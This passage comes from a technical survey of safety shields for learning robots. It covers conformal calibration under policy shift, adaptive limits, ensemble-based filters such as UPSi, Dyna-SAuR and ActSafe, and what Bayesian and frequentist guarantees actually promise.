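The reweighting gives each calibration example a weight equal to how often its state and action occur under the new policy, divided by how often they occur in the calibration data. Suppose 95 of 100 calibration movements are gentle, with errors up to 1 cm, and five are fast, with errors up to 5 cm. The ordinary 90% limit is the 91st smallest error, so it is at most 1 cm. If the new policy makes fast movements half the time, that limit may cover only about half of all movements. Reweighting gives each gentle movement a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each fast one a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. Fast movements then make up half of the total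 weight, which raises the limit to 5 cm.

To estimate the weights, Mittal and Gupta train a classifier to tell old situations from new ones. This needs no outcomes from the new policy, so a designer could recalibrate before the robot acts on its predictions. They prove that coverage falls by at most the distance between the real new mix of situations and the mix the estimated weights imply. In their experiment, this distance stayed below one percentage point. But when some weights are large, the limit depends on a few examples. Capping the weights at five reduced this dependence, but it cut coverage to 83.8% at the largest shift.

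The method cannot account for situations missing from the calibration data. If none of the 100 movements had been fast, there would have been no fast movements to weight more heavily. The method therefore helps when a shield makes rare situations common, but it fails for unvisited hazards, which the limit on disagreement is meant to catch. The experiment was also easier than real use would be. Mittal and Gupta reweighted recorded movements instead of deploying a new policy, and they told the classifier which feature had changed. Over many steps, a new policy also changes which states the robot visits, and the weights must account for that change.

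The problem is even harder when other agents react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a controller that keeps a calibrated distance from other agents. They respond to the new distance, so their behaviour no longer matches the calibration data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the policy depends on the calibration data, which in turn depend on the policy. Its method updates the policy step by step and makes the conformal limit robust to each change.

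A limit calibrated under one policy holds only for that policy, so *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset for the difference between the current policy and the next. The offset depends on an assumed bound on how much the scores can change between the two policies. Small policy changes keep the offset small, but a designer has to justify the bound for the real environment.

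### Limits that adjust while the agent acts

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the fixed calibration set. After every step, it compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the limit. In one common version, the limit $\Gamma_t$ on the prediction error changes by

$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t + \eta\,(e_t - \delta),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, $\delta$ is the target miss rate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\delta = 0.02$, one miss raises the limit as much as 49 steps without a miss lower it.

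Adding up the changes over $T$ steps shows why this works without exchangeable data:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \delta = \frac{\Gamma_{T+1} - \Gamma_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the prediction errors are bounded, the limit cannot grow indefinitely, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ increases. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches $\delta$, even if a shield keeps changing the agent's behaviour.

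*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on this approach for robots whose friction, mass or gravity can change between episodes. A model estimates the current dynamics from recent transitions. When the robot nears a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and subtracts a multiple of $\Gamma_t$ from the predicted distance to the hazard. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that remain safe. If none is safe, it takes the one with the best score.

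They tested the shield with two simulated robots on four tasks, together with a training objective that discourages risky actions. With both, the robots broke the safety rules less often than with the comparison methods and kept competitive rewards. This also held when the physical parameters lay outside the training range. The shield alone also helped, but less. In the car robot's navigation task, the average time per episode rose from 3.9 to 5.1 seconds. Each result comes from three training runs.

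The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experiments might suggest. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average rate of violations is at most $\delta + \bar{\epsilon}(1-\delta)$, where $\bar{\epsilon} \in [0,1]$ allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. If $\delta$ is 2% and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is 0.1, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem does not limit $\bar{\epsilon}$ in advance, and if $\bar{\epsilon}$ is 1, the bound is 100%. The proof also assumes that the prediction error stays within $\Gamma_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, but adaptive updating controls only how often this happens on average over time.

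A low average miss rate can hide the failures that matter. A rate of 2% over 10,000 steps allows 200 misses, and all of them could occur on the same icy corner. The limit shrinks on dry roads, so it is smallest when the car reaches the ice, and it grows only after the model has been wrong there. That is too late if the first mistake destroys the robot. Kwon and colleagues warn that designers could become falsely confident if they trust the guarantees when the assumptions don't hold, or if the data used to train the dynamics model cover extreme conditions poorly.

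The method also needs to measure its prediction errors. The shield of Kwon and colleagues uses measured states, so it can compare each prediction with the next measurement. A latent shield could compare the predicted code with the encoder's output for the next image. But if the encoder omits a hazard, both codes lack it and the update detects no error.

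## Keeping the agent where the model is certain while it learns

Calibrating a limit on held-out data is difficult early in learning, when the agent has little data and its model mislabels many states. A strict shield then stops the agent from collecting the data that would correct those labels. A loose shield permits violations, and the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

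### Switching the shield on late

An untrained violation predictor is especially harmful in latent shielding. When every action looks unsafe, the agent acts at random, and whenever the shield intervenes, a fixed penalty replaces the reward in the training data.

He and colleagues therefore use a shield introduction schedule, which keeps the shield off until the violation predictor's loss levels off. In Visual Grid World, the agent ran ten episodes without a shield, the first five with random actions. The shield was then active in every third episode up to episode 20, in every other episode up to episode 30, and in all later ones. So about 22 of the first 30 episodes, or 11,000 steps, ran without the shield. The researchers also lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. With 20 rollouts per check, the shield at first stepped in only if at least 11 were unsafe, but by the end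 three were enough.

Over the first 100 episodes on the fixed grid, agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward than agents whose shield was on from the start. That comparison did not measure violations, so it does not show how many more the schedule caused. In Cliff Driver, the shield stayed off for 60 episodes, and the agent acted randomly in 50 of them. When the controls stuck 10% of the time, the agent averaged 58 violations during training, compared with 90 for the unshielded agent and 24 for the agent whose shield used the real simulator. He et al. call visiting unsafe states a necessary sacrifice unless designers can train the model beforehand.

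A loss that has levelled off is also weak evidence that the predictor is ready. If five of the first 5,000 steps were violations, a predictor that labelled every step safe would have a low, flat loss.

### Planning with every ensemble member

Designers can avoid the unprotected phase by starting the agent in a region that is already safe and letting it move outwards. Three methods do this for simulated robots whose states are measured directly. These methods don't need a violation predictor because engineers write the safety rule as limits on quantities such as angles and positions.

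The first method is ensemble model predictive safety certification, by Gronauer and colleagues. It uses the safety limits and 8,000 recorded transitions from a controller that performs the task poorly but keeps the robot stable. At 50 steps per second, that is less than three minutes of data. Five networks learn the dynamics from these data, and each predicts its own tube around the planned path.

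For each action $a$ that the agent proposes, the filter looks for a plan $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert a - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_n^{(i)} \subseteq \mathbb{S} \;\text{ for all } n, \qquad E_N^{(i)} \subseteq \mathbb{T},$$

where the constraints must hold for every ensemble member $i$. Here $E_n^{(i)}$ is the cross-section of member $i$'s tube at step $n$, $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states within the safety limits, and $\mathbb{T}$ is the terminal set, a region in which a backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot carries out only $u_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step.

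The terminal set keeps the agent near its data, because every plan must be able to return the agent there within $N$ steps. The set must grow for the agent to learn anything new. After each round of training, the method redraws it as the convex hull (the smallest region without dents that contains them) of all the states where the filter found a valid plan. To limit the effect of model errors, the filter uses the hull from several rounds earlier. On a simulated pendulum, a longer delay led to fewer violations but also to less reward.

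Gronauer and colleagues argue that the method is safe if a safe backup controller exists, the robot starts in the region where that controller works, the disturbances are bounded and the dynamics smooth, and the ensemble is "sufficiently accurate". An ensemble is sufficiently accurate if the real state always lies inside at least one member's tube or between the tubes. They call this accuracy assumption very strong, since a model is accurate only where it has data.

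They tested the method on a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-joint arm and a drone, with five training runs each. It had fewer violations than the five other safe-learning methods they compared it with and earned only slightly less reward than the best of them. Adding a handwritten model whose parameters were 20% off reduced violations about tenfold, but eliminated them only on the pendulum. The filter usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case on the arm it failed in about 39%. After $N$ failures in a row, the method turns the safety limits into penalties, so the planner may break them.

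The method does not directly limit disagreement between ensemble members, so it can accept a plan through an unfamiliar region where every member is wrong. Frauenknecht and colleagues give this as a likely cause of the method's failures in their tests comparing it with UPSi.

### UPSi: planning only through the certain set

UPSi adds the missing limit with a certain set $\mathbb{C}$, which contains the states and actions whose gain is at least $\xi$. The gain is the share of the predicted variance that comes from noise instead of disagreement between the ensemble members. Frauenknecht and colleagues set $\xi$ to 0.9 for a pendulum and a drone, and to 0.7 for a pole on a cart. In one dimension, a gain of at least 0.9 means that the standard deviation between the members' predictions is at most a third of the standard deviation of the predicted noise. With a threshold of 0.7, it can be up to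 65%.

UPSi combines the members into a single average prediction and builds one tube around it. The filter then solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert a - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{P}_n \subseteq \mathbb{S}, \quad \mathcal{P}_n \times \{u_n\} \subseteq \mathbb{C}, \quad \mathcal{P}_N \subseteq \mathbb{T},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_n$ is the tube's cross-section at step $n$. Every state the robot might reach must therefore be both safe and familiar. The full version also lets a feedback controller steer the robot back towards the planned path, which keeps the tube narrow.

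The main theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. It assumes unbiased predictions and enough predicted noise inside the certain set, and that the real noise is bounded. It also assumes that the dynamics, the noise and the gain change smoothly, at rates the designers can bound.

UPSi needs further assumptions to prove that a safe plan will always exist. The starting controller must keep the robot in a safe region where its data make the ensemble certain, and the certain set must never shrink as data accumulate. Two other assumptions cover the terminal set and how the tubes change when the filter replans.

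Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating 100,000 runs of the pole-and-cart system, all of which stayed inside the tube. They used a highly accurate model and the true smoothness and noise bounds, so the test confirms the geometry of the tubes but doesn't show that an ensemble trained on little data meets the theorem's assumptions.

The learning experiments use a simpler filter than the full method. It has no feedback controller, checks only the planned path against the certain set instead of the whole tube, and can exceed the safety limits at a high penalty. It also treats the noise at each step as independent when it builds the tube, while the full method allows for noise that pushes the same way every time. Suppose that, in one dimension, the predicted noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, the designers assume it never exceeds 3 cm, and errors neither grow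 nor shrink by themselves. After ten steps, the full method's tube extends 30 cm to either side of the path, and the simpler filter's extends $3\sqrt{10}$, or about 9.5 cm. If there is a wall 20 cm from the path, the full method rejects the plan and the simpler one accepts it.

Frauenknecht and colleagues state that these simplifications break the formal guarantees. When the simpler filter finds no plan, it follows the rest of the last valid plan. When that runs out, it lets the agent's own action through unfiltered.

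Across eight training runs per task, UPSi had fewer violations than the 2024 method on all three tasks, with larger improvements on the cart and the drone. Its reward matched that of an agent without a filter. The table compares the two filters, with ranges from the lowest to the highest value across training runs.

| | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
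| Training steps without a valid plan, 2024 method | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed after training, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed after training, 2024 method | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Planning time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
| Planning time per step, 2024 method | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.1 s | 4.7–37 s |

UPSi intervened more often and still found valid plans more often. Many of its changes may have been tiny, since the filter always picks the closest acceptable action. But a drone can't wait ten seconds for each action, so the method is still limited to simulation for systems of that size. The comparison may also favour UPSi somewhat, because Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned its settings with a grid search, while the 2024 method ran with the settings its own paper had reported as best.

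The simpler tube allows for noise but not for the disagreement that the certain set still permits. On the cart, $\xi$ is 0.7 and the plan covers 15 steps. Suppose the average prediction is off by 65% of the noise's standard deviation at every step, always in the same direction. In the one-dimensional picture, the error after 15 steps is 9.8 standard deviations and the tube reaches 12, which leaves little room for the noise.

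### Dyna-SAuR: a filter trained to avoid failure and uncertainty

UPSi plans afresh at every step. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* moves that work into training. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a filter by reinforcement learning inside the ensemble. The inputs are a definition of failure and a set of starting data. Each round then has three stages:

1. An ensemble of seven networks trains on all the data collected so far. A limit on the uncertainty caused by missing data determines which states and actions belong to the certain set.
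2. A filter policy trains entirely on rollouts from the ensemble. Training stops when the average rollout stops getting longer, so the filter doesn't have to reach any particular level of safety.
3. The agent's own policy trains behind the filter, on rollouts and on 40,000 steps in the real environment. The agent pays a penalty proportional to how far the filter moves each action. The real transitions join the data for the next round.

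In stage 2, the filter policy earns a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. If the rollout reaches a failure or leaves the certain set, the policy receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the rollout ends. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that penalty is −100. UNISafe also treats excessive disagreement as a failure. Seo and colleagues train that filter on a fixed log, whereas Dyna-SAuR repeats the process as the data grow.

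With this reward, the filter's value $Q$ gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps until a failure or an exit from the certain set:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\geq\; \log_{\gamma}\!\left(\frac{1 - Q\,(1-\gamma)}{2}\right).$$

A value of 50, for example, implies at least 138 steps on average. The bound holds for the exact value inside the model, but the filter learns only an approximate value.

The filter policy outputs a line that divides the action space. The filter allows actions on one side and moves any other action to the nearest allowed one. For a cart with a single force between −1 and 1, an output of 0.2 allows every force above −0.6, and an output of 0.9 allows only forces above 0.8. Training slightly penalises large outputs, so the filter doesn't restrict the agent more than it needs to. Some actions always remain allowed, so the filter cannot signal that no action is safe.

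The researchers tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart had to carry a pole to a goal at 4.1 metres on a track that ends at 4.8 metres, without letting it tip more than about 24 degrees. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run and earned more reward than the other safe-learning methods. In the second, a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high, and Dyna-SAuR earned about as much reward as the best of the other methods.

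On both tasks it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than every other method tested. But none of those methods restricts the agent to states where a model is certain. One keeps failures low only on average, one learns its filter by interacting with the environment, and one uses the same kind of ensemble without a safety mechanism. The experiments did not include UPSi or the 2024 method, so we can't tell which of the three filters is safest.

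The certain set can grow even though the filter keeps the agent inside it, because the limit allows some uncertainty. Suppose uncertainty rises one unit for every 10 cm from the nearest data, and the limit is three units. The agent can go 30 cm beyond its data, and after retraining it can go another 30 cm. On the cart, this let the agent reach a goal far from its starting data, and reward rose gradually over the rounds.

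The walker has 17 state variables and six motors, so its certain set can grow in many more directions than the cart's. Reward started high but stagnated, and the set expanded less than on the cart. The researchers consider the difficulty of expanding the set efficiently in high-dimensional spaces a limitation of the method. They suggest deliberately exploring the dynamics, as ActSafe, a method for active exploration under safety constraints, already does.

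### The certain set relies on the ensemble it is meant to check

UPSi's guarantee depends on the model being accurate inside the certain set, but the set contains the states where the ensemble members agree. The proof's assumptions about bias and noise amount to assuming that the ensemble is right wherever its members agree. An error that all members share causes no disagreement, so it doesn't remove a state from the set.

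Suppose a robot measures its position and speed but not whether the floor is wet, and all its data come from dry floors. On a wet floor, its networks receive the same inputs as on a dry one. The ensemble members agree, the gain is close to 1, and the filter classes the state as certain. The tube then contains every stopping point possible on a dry floor, and the robot slides out of it.

Growing the terminal set can make an ensemble's mistake worse. If the ensemble wrongly predicts that the robot can return from some state, the filter accepts a plan through that state. The state can then join the terminal set, and later plans may end there. UPSi's theory adds the whole tube around each accepted plan, including states the robot never reached. The practical version stores only states the robot actually visited, removes outliers, and ignores states shortly before an episode was cut off. The theory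 also assumes that the certain set never shrinks, so it has no step for removing a state that turns out to be dangerous.

New data from such a state can correct the ensemble, but only if the robot survives the first visit.

The Dyna-SAuR paper gives the best direct evidence that a model is accurate where it is certain. It compared the predictions of five successive models on the cart task with the true next state, over a grid of states with 32 random actions in each. Every state-action pair in the certain set had an error below 0.01, and the region where the model was accurate was much larger than the certain set. The ensemble was therefore too cautious on this task, which is safer for a shield than being overconfident.

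The grid covered only two slices of the four-dimensional state space. In one, the pole stood upright and still while the cart's position and speed varied. In the other, the cart stood still in the centre while the pole moved. To reach the goal, the agent has to move fast near the end of the track with a tilted pole, and neither slice includes this. The test also measured single-step errors, and the researchers did not repeat it on the walker.

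In an overview of this work, Frauenknecht and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty an expressive indicator of model error "assuming sufficient model capacity", meaning networks large enough to represent the real dynamics. Large networks slow down filters that plan at every step. The networks in the UPSi experiments have two layers of 16 units, even for the drone with its 12 state variables. Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 units per layer because planning time grows with network size. Small networks of the same shape are likely to make the same simplifications, and the ensemble members would then agree on those simplifications. Dyna-SAuR doesn't plan through its networks when the agent acts, so it can use four layers of 200 units.

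### What the starting data must contain

| Method and task | Steps before the shield first acts | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shielding, Visual Grid World | 5,000 | random, then the agent's own policy |
| Latent shielding, Cliff Driver | 1,200 | mostly random |
| 2024 method, all tasks | 8,000 | weak but safe controller |
| UPSi, pole on a cart | 8,192 | stabilising controller |
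| UPSi, drone | 65,536 | stabilising controller |
| Dyna-SAuR, pole on a cart | 30,000 | stabilising controller, half the actions random |
| Dyna-SAuR, walker | 4,000,000 | partly trained walking agent, half the actions random |

Latent shielding needs examples of violations, but methods with written safety limits can start without any. These methods need data from a region where the robot is already safe, with enough variety in the actions for the ensemble to predict their effects there. If the controller always responds to a state in the same way, the ensemble learns nothing about other actions, and a filter that limits uncertainty will block nearly everything the agent proposes.

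Dyna-SAuR needs the most data because its filter approves a whole range of actions at once, so the ensemble must be accurate across that range. Trying five levels of force on one motor in a given state takes five samples, but trying every combination on six motors takes $5^6$, or 15,625. The data need to cover only a small region of states, and the walker did later learn a gait that its starting data didn't contain. But at 50 steps per second, collecting 4,000,000 steps would take 22 hours. The researchers also collected these data without safety constraints, and the failure counts for all methods exclude this phase, though a physical robot would have to go through it.

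The researchers note that logged data from any policy could replace the controller's. For example, a company could use years of recordings from human-operated robots, provided the operators varied their actions enough.

### How a working shield starves the violation predictor

Agents that learn from images usually can't rely on written safety limits, so their shields need a violation predictor. An effective shield prevents most violations, which leaves the predictor with fewer examples to learn from.

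Suppose an agent collects 100,000 steps without a shield, and 500 of them are violations. It then collects 900,000 steps with the shield on, and 50 of them are violations. The share of violations in the log has fallen from 0.5% to 0.055%. Latent shielding trains on batches of 2,500 steps, so the average number of violations per batch drops from 12.5 to 1.4. If the log keeps only the latest 900,000 steps, the early violations are gone, and only about one batch in seven contains a violation.

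Overall accuracy will not reveal the problem, because a predictor that always outputs "safe" is right more than 99.9% of the time in the full log. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026), which studies safety monitors for systems such as drones, warns that a predictor trained on such data can score well and still miss critical unsafe states. Designers should therefore track the share of real violations that the predictor detects.

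In their experiments, He and colleagues saw a possible sign of starvation. They compared what three agents' world models predicted for the same ten actions in Visual Grid World, and the model with the violation predictor matched the real images best. They suggest that the world model of the agent with the simulator-based shield did worse partly because that agent never entered unsafe states, which made those states hard to represent. This was a visual comparison of a single sequence, and the violation predictor's extra training signal could also explain the difference.

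Keeping old data helps prevent forgetting. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) stores safe and unsafe experience in separate memories and draws more often from the unsafe one, because a network easily forgets rare examples when new data replace old. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) suggests that a memory that never deletes anything may be enough to keep the world model from forgetting. In its experiments on learning several tasks in sequence, a world model with such a memory retained essentially everything the researchers could measure about the earlier tasks, but the agent's policy still lost its old skills. If the same happens with safety, an agent could forget how to avoid a hazard that its world model still predicts correctly.

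Another option is to give unsafe examples more weight in the loss. *SafeDreamer* (2023), a Dreamer agent trained to keep its safety costs low, does this for its cost predictor, and its experiments suggest that a higher weight may help to reduce costs. The weight also changes what the predictor's output means. If the true probability of a violation is $p$ and unsafe examples count $w$ times as much as safe ones, the loss is lowest when the predictor outputs

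$$q = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + 1 - p}.$$

He and colleagues use a weight of three, which makes the predictor cautious because its output passes 50% once the true probability passes 25%. Balancing the million-step log above would take a weight of about 1,800. A state with a true risk of 0.1% would then get an output of 64%, and a shield that compared this number with a 5% limit would block almost everything. Designers who know the weight can recover the probability with $p = q/(q + w(1-q))$, but no weight adds information about hazards missing from the log.

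Dyna-SAuR instead gets its failure examples from imagined rollouts. Its filter trains on many rollouts that start shortly before an earlier imagined failure. Removing both this feature and the matching one for high-reward rollouts increased the number of real failures. The method can label an imagined state without having seen a real failure because engineers specified what counts as one. A latent world model would have to label imagined states with the same predictor that has too few failures to learn from.

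The shortage of new violation examples also matters after training ends. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that policies trained with a shield caused more violations once it was removed than policies trained without one, and concluded that the shield has to stay on during use. A latent shield would then have to keep detecting violations with a predictor that has received almost no new examples of them since the shield began working.

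## What Bayesian and frequentist confidence statements promise

Most guarantees for learned shields hold only "with 95% probability" or similar, which can mean two things. A Bayesian statement states the probability of a violation given the data and a prior, which expresses what the designers believed before they had any data. A frequentist statement means that if designers repeated the whole experiment many times, the procedure for computing the bound would give a wrong bound in at most a specified share of the repetitions.

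Suppose a car crosses a bridge 100 times without skidding. The engineers know that the surface is either sound, so the car never skids, or worn, so it skids on 2% of crossings. If they thought both equally likely beforehand, the probability that the surface is worn is now about 12%, and the risk of a skid on the next crossing is 0.23%. If they started out 90% sure that it was worn, that probability is now 54% and the risk is 1.1%.

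A frequentist engineer needs no prior. If the risk were 3% or more, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a skid. A rule of reporting "below 3%" after every clean test is therefore wrong in fewer than 5% of tests, whatever the surface. The 5% limits how often the rule errs over repeated tests, and is not the probability that this bridge's risk is 3% or more. If every bridge in a town had a risk of 4%, about 1.7% of the tests would end without a skid, and the bound reported after each of those clean tests would be false.

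This matters for shields because training steers the agent towards actions that the shield wrongly allows. If 1,000 manoeuvres each carry a 4% risk and the shield allows any manoeuvre with 100 clean trials, about 17 will pass by luck, and the agent may learn to rely on them. A Bayesian calculation whose prior gave every manoeuvre a 4% risk would reject all 17, but one with a more optimistic prior might not.

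### What an ensemble's spread can mean

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian view of a neural ensemble, treating its members as approximate samples from the posterior, the distribution over models that combines the prior with the data. The bootstrap samples that Chua and colleagues use suggest a frequentist view, in which the ensemble's spread estimates how much the predictions would vary if the agent collected its log again.

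Without further argument, the ensemble's spread is neither a Bayesian nor a frequentist confidence statement. For the Bayesian reading, the designers would have to state a prior, and each kind of model would have to appear in the ensemble in proportion to its posterior probability. Random starting weights do not express anyone's beliefs about the environment, and ordinary training is designed to find a good fit, not to sample representatively from all good fits. For the frequentist reading, someone would have to prove how often an interval based on the spread misses the truth. The bootstrap captures variation in the data, but not errors that every member makes regardless of the data.

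The two readings also lead to different shields. If the ensemble members are posterior samples, the average of their predicted risks estimates the probability of a violation, and the shield should compare that average with its limit $\Delta$. If the members represent a set that should contain the true model, the shield should compare the highest predicted risk with $\Delta$.

The worst-member rule can underestimate the true risk even when the ensemble members are perfect posterior samples. Suppose the true dynamics and five members were six independent draws from the same posterior. Each would be equally likely to give the highest risk for a proposed action, so the true risk would exceed that of the worst member one time in six, or about 17%. Reducing this to 5% would take 19 members.

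### Counting how often the agent has tried each action

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a frequentist statement for environments small enough for the agent to count its visits. For a 30-step check, their bound for a learned model (Theorem 2) requires the model's next-state probabilities to be within a total variation distance of 0.003 of the true ones. Theorem 3 gives a number of tries that ensures this accuracy.

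The model here is just a table of frequencies. If the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ 1,000 times and reached state $s'$ 700 times, the estimated probability is 0.7. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated transition probabilities from a given state are within $\alpha$ of the true ones if the agent has tried each relevant action there at least

$$m \geq \frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|A|\,|S|}{\delta}$$

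times, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. In a grid world where each cell has only four possible successors, designers can replace $|S|$ with 4. With four actions, 95% confidence and $\alpha = 0.003$, this gives

$$m \geq \frac{16}{0.000009}\,\ln 640 \approx 11.5 \text{ million}.$$

In a grid of 100 cells, the requirement is 4.6 billion steps, or about three years at 50 steps per second. The agents in the Atari experiments trained for only 10 million steps.

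The requirement is even higher in practice, because Theorem 2 needs the condition to hold in every state and Theorem 3 covers only one state at a time. For 95% confidence in all 100 cells at once, $\delta$ has to be 100 times smaller, which raises the count to about 19.7 million. Reducing the error raises the count much faster than increasing the confidence does, because $\delta$ appears only inside the logarithm. Under the stricter condition from the 2024 paper, with an error of 0.0015, every count quadruples.

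However, the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound each successor's error separately, then adds the errors as if all were as large as possible at once. The table lists how many tries of each action other calculations require for the same accuracy of 0.003.

| Calculation | Tries of each action |
|---|---|
| Theorem 3 as published | 11.5 million |
| Theorem 3 without a spare factor of two in its proof | 5.7 million |
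| Inequality for the whole distribution at once | 390,000 |
| Average error reaches 0.003, with four equally likely successors | 53,000 |
| Every try has led to the same successor | 1,500 |

The third row uses the standard form of an inequality that Goodall and Belardinelli adopt in *RECREG*. The fourth row describes only the average error, so it is not a guarantee. The last row is a guarantee, because 1,500 tries with the same outcome would be very unlikely if an action had at least a 0.3% chance of leading somewhere else. A grid world with predictable movement therefore needs thousands of times fewer tries than Theorem 3 requires.

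A working shield makes the required counts harder to reach. In this example, the theorem exempts actions that the agent's policy takes with a probability below about 0.02%. If the policy keeps proposing a dangerous action and the shield keeps blocking it, the action is not exempt, but its count never rises.

### The assumption that the truth lies within a multiple of the spread

In a continuous environment the agent practically never returns to exactly the same state, so counting does not work. Designers need an assumption that lets data from one state support conclusions about its neighbours. As and colleagues assume a well-calibrated model, with a mean prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ due to missing data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f$ must satisfy

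$$|f_j(z) - \mu_j(z)| \leq \beta\,\sigma_j(z)$$

for every state–action pair $z$, every component $j$ of the state, and every episode of training. The multiplier $\beta$ may grow as training goes on.

This is a frequentist statement, even if the model is Bayesian, and it is much stricter than the calibration described in earlier sections. A 95% interval may miss the truth in 5% of cases, but this bound must hold in every case at once. For a single normally distributed prediction, an interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side gives 95% confidence. For 1,000 independent predictions, the multiplier must rise to about 4.1 to give 95% confidence that all the intervals contain the truth.

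For Gaussian processes, the assumption follows from a theorem that As and colleagues take from Rothfuss and colleagues. The theorem requires Gaussian noise and a true function that the kernel can represent with a norm of at most $B$. The kernel is the formula that determines how closely the outcomes at two inputs resemble each other, and the norm measures how sharply the function varies relative to the kernel. The designers have to choose both the kernel and $B$.

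Suppose a Gaussian process models how much a car's braking deviates from normal along a road. Its kernel has a length scale of 1 metre, and its standard deviation far from any data is 1 m/s. One exact measurement at a dry spot shows no deviation. The standard deviation is then 0.10 m/s at a point 10 centimetres further on and 0.99 m/s at 2 metres. Without measurement noise, $\beta$ can equal the norm bound $B$, so a designer who assumes $B = 2$ can rule out deviations above 0.2 m/s at 10 centimetres. But if ice begins within those 10 centimetres and changes the braking by 0.8 m/s, the deviation is four times the bound. The true function then has a norm of at least 8, which the measurement at the dry spot could not reveal.

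A Bayesian would instead assume that the road's braking profile is a random draw from the Gaussian process. With this kind of kernel, such a draw has an infinite norm with probability one, so the theorem does not cover it. The Bayesian and frequentist readings of the same model therefore rest on incompatible assumptions.

ActSafe has no corresponding proof for neural ensembles. For these, As and colleagues suggest recalibrating with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues, but that method corrects average coverage on held-out data and cannot establish a bound at every state. UPSi's assumptions about its certain set are also unproven. In the practical version of ActSafe, the plausible models are the ensemble members, so the method relies on the true dynamics being no more dangerous than the worst member. Singh's measurements also make a single multiplier doubtful, since the factor that restored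 coverage rose from 6.6 to 42 as the rollout got longer.

### ActSafe: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

ActSafe is not a shield, because it restricts the agent's whole policy and does not veto individual actions. In its main phase, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f'}\; J_c(\pi, f') \leq d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward of an episode, $J_c$ the expected total cost, and $d$ the cost limit. The plausible models are those that satisfy the calibration bound. The policy's reward comes from the most favourable plausible model, which encourages the agent to try promising things, and its cost comes from the least favourable one.

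If the cost limit is 25 and five plausible models predict costs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 for a policy, ActSafe rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average is 22. More data may rule out the model that predicts 40, and ActSafe could then accept the policy. In an initial phase, ActSafe ignores the reward and chooses the policies that lead through the most uncertain states while staying within the cost limit, so that the set of policies it can certify as safe grows faster.

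The main theorem covers the Gaussian-process version. If the engineers supply at least one safe policy to start from, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the policy is also close to the best one the method could have reached safely. The bound on that number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. The safety guarantee concerns the expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode may exceed the limit.

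As and colleagues tested this version on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each. ActSafe incurred no safety costs while learning. A variant that planned with the average prediction incurred costs, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe ended with somewhat lower rewards than both. Because ActSafe and the variant differ only in the pessimism, comparing them helps show its effect.

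For camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent state-space models (RSSMs). On three Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs each, it violated the cost limit much less than the other three methods. On harder versions of the tasks, where the agent earned reward only for reaching the goal, ActSafe earned far more than an agent that explored without seeking uncertainty, and it exceeded the limit on only one task.

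The proof does not cover these experiments. Each experiment also began with 200,000 steps in which costs did not count, because As and colleagues consider safety impractical for a network with random starting weights and no prior knowledge. This warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but at 50 steps per second it would last more than an hour, with the car driving unprotected.

### Two recovery shields with different models

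Goodall and Belardinelli's two recovery shields from 2026 both check the backup policy and divide a total permitted risk $\epsilon$ into a budget $\epsilon_t$ for each step. They use different models, so their proofs need different assumptions.

| | Gaussian-process recovery shield | *RECREG* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One Gaussian process per state variable | Table of frequencies, or DreamerV3's RSSM for images |
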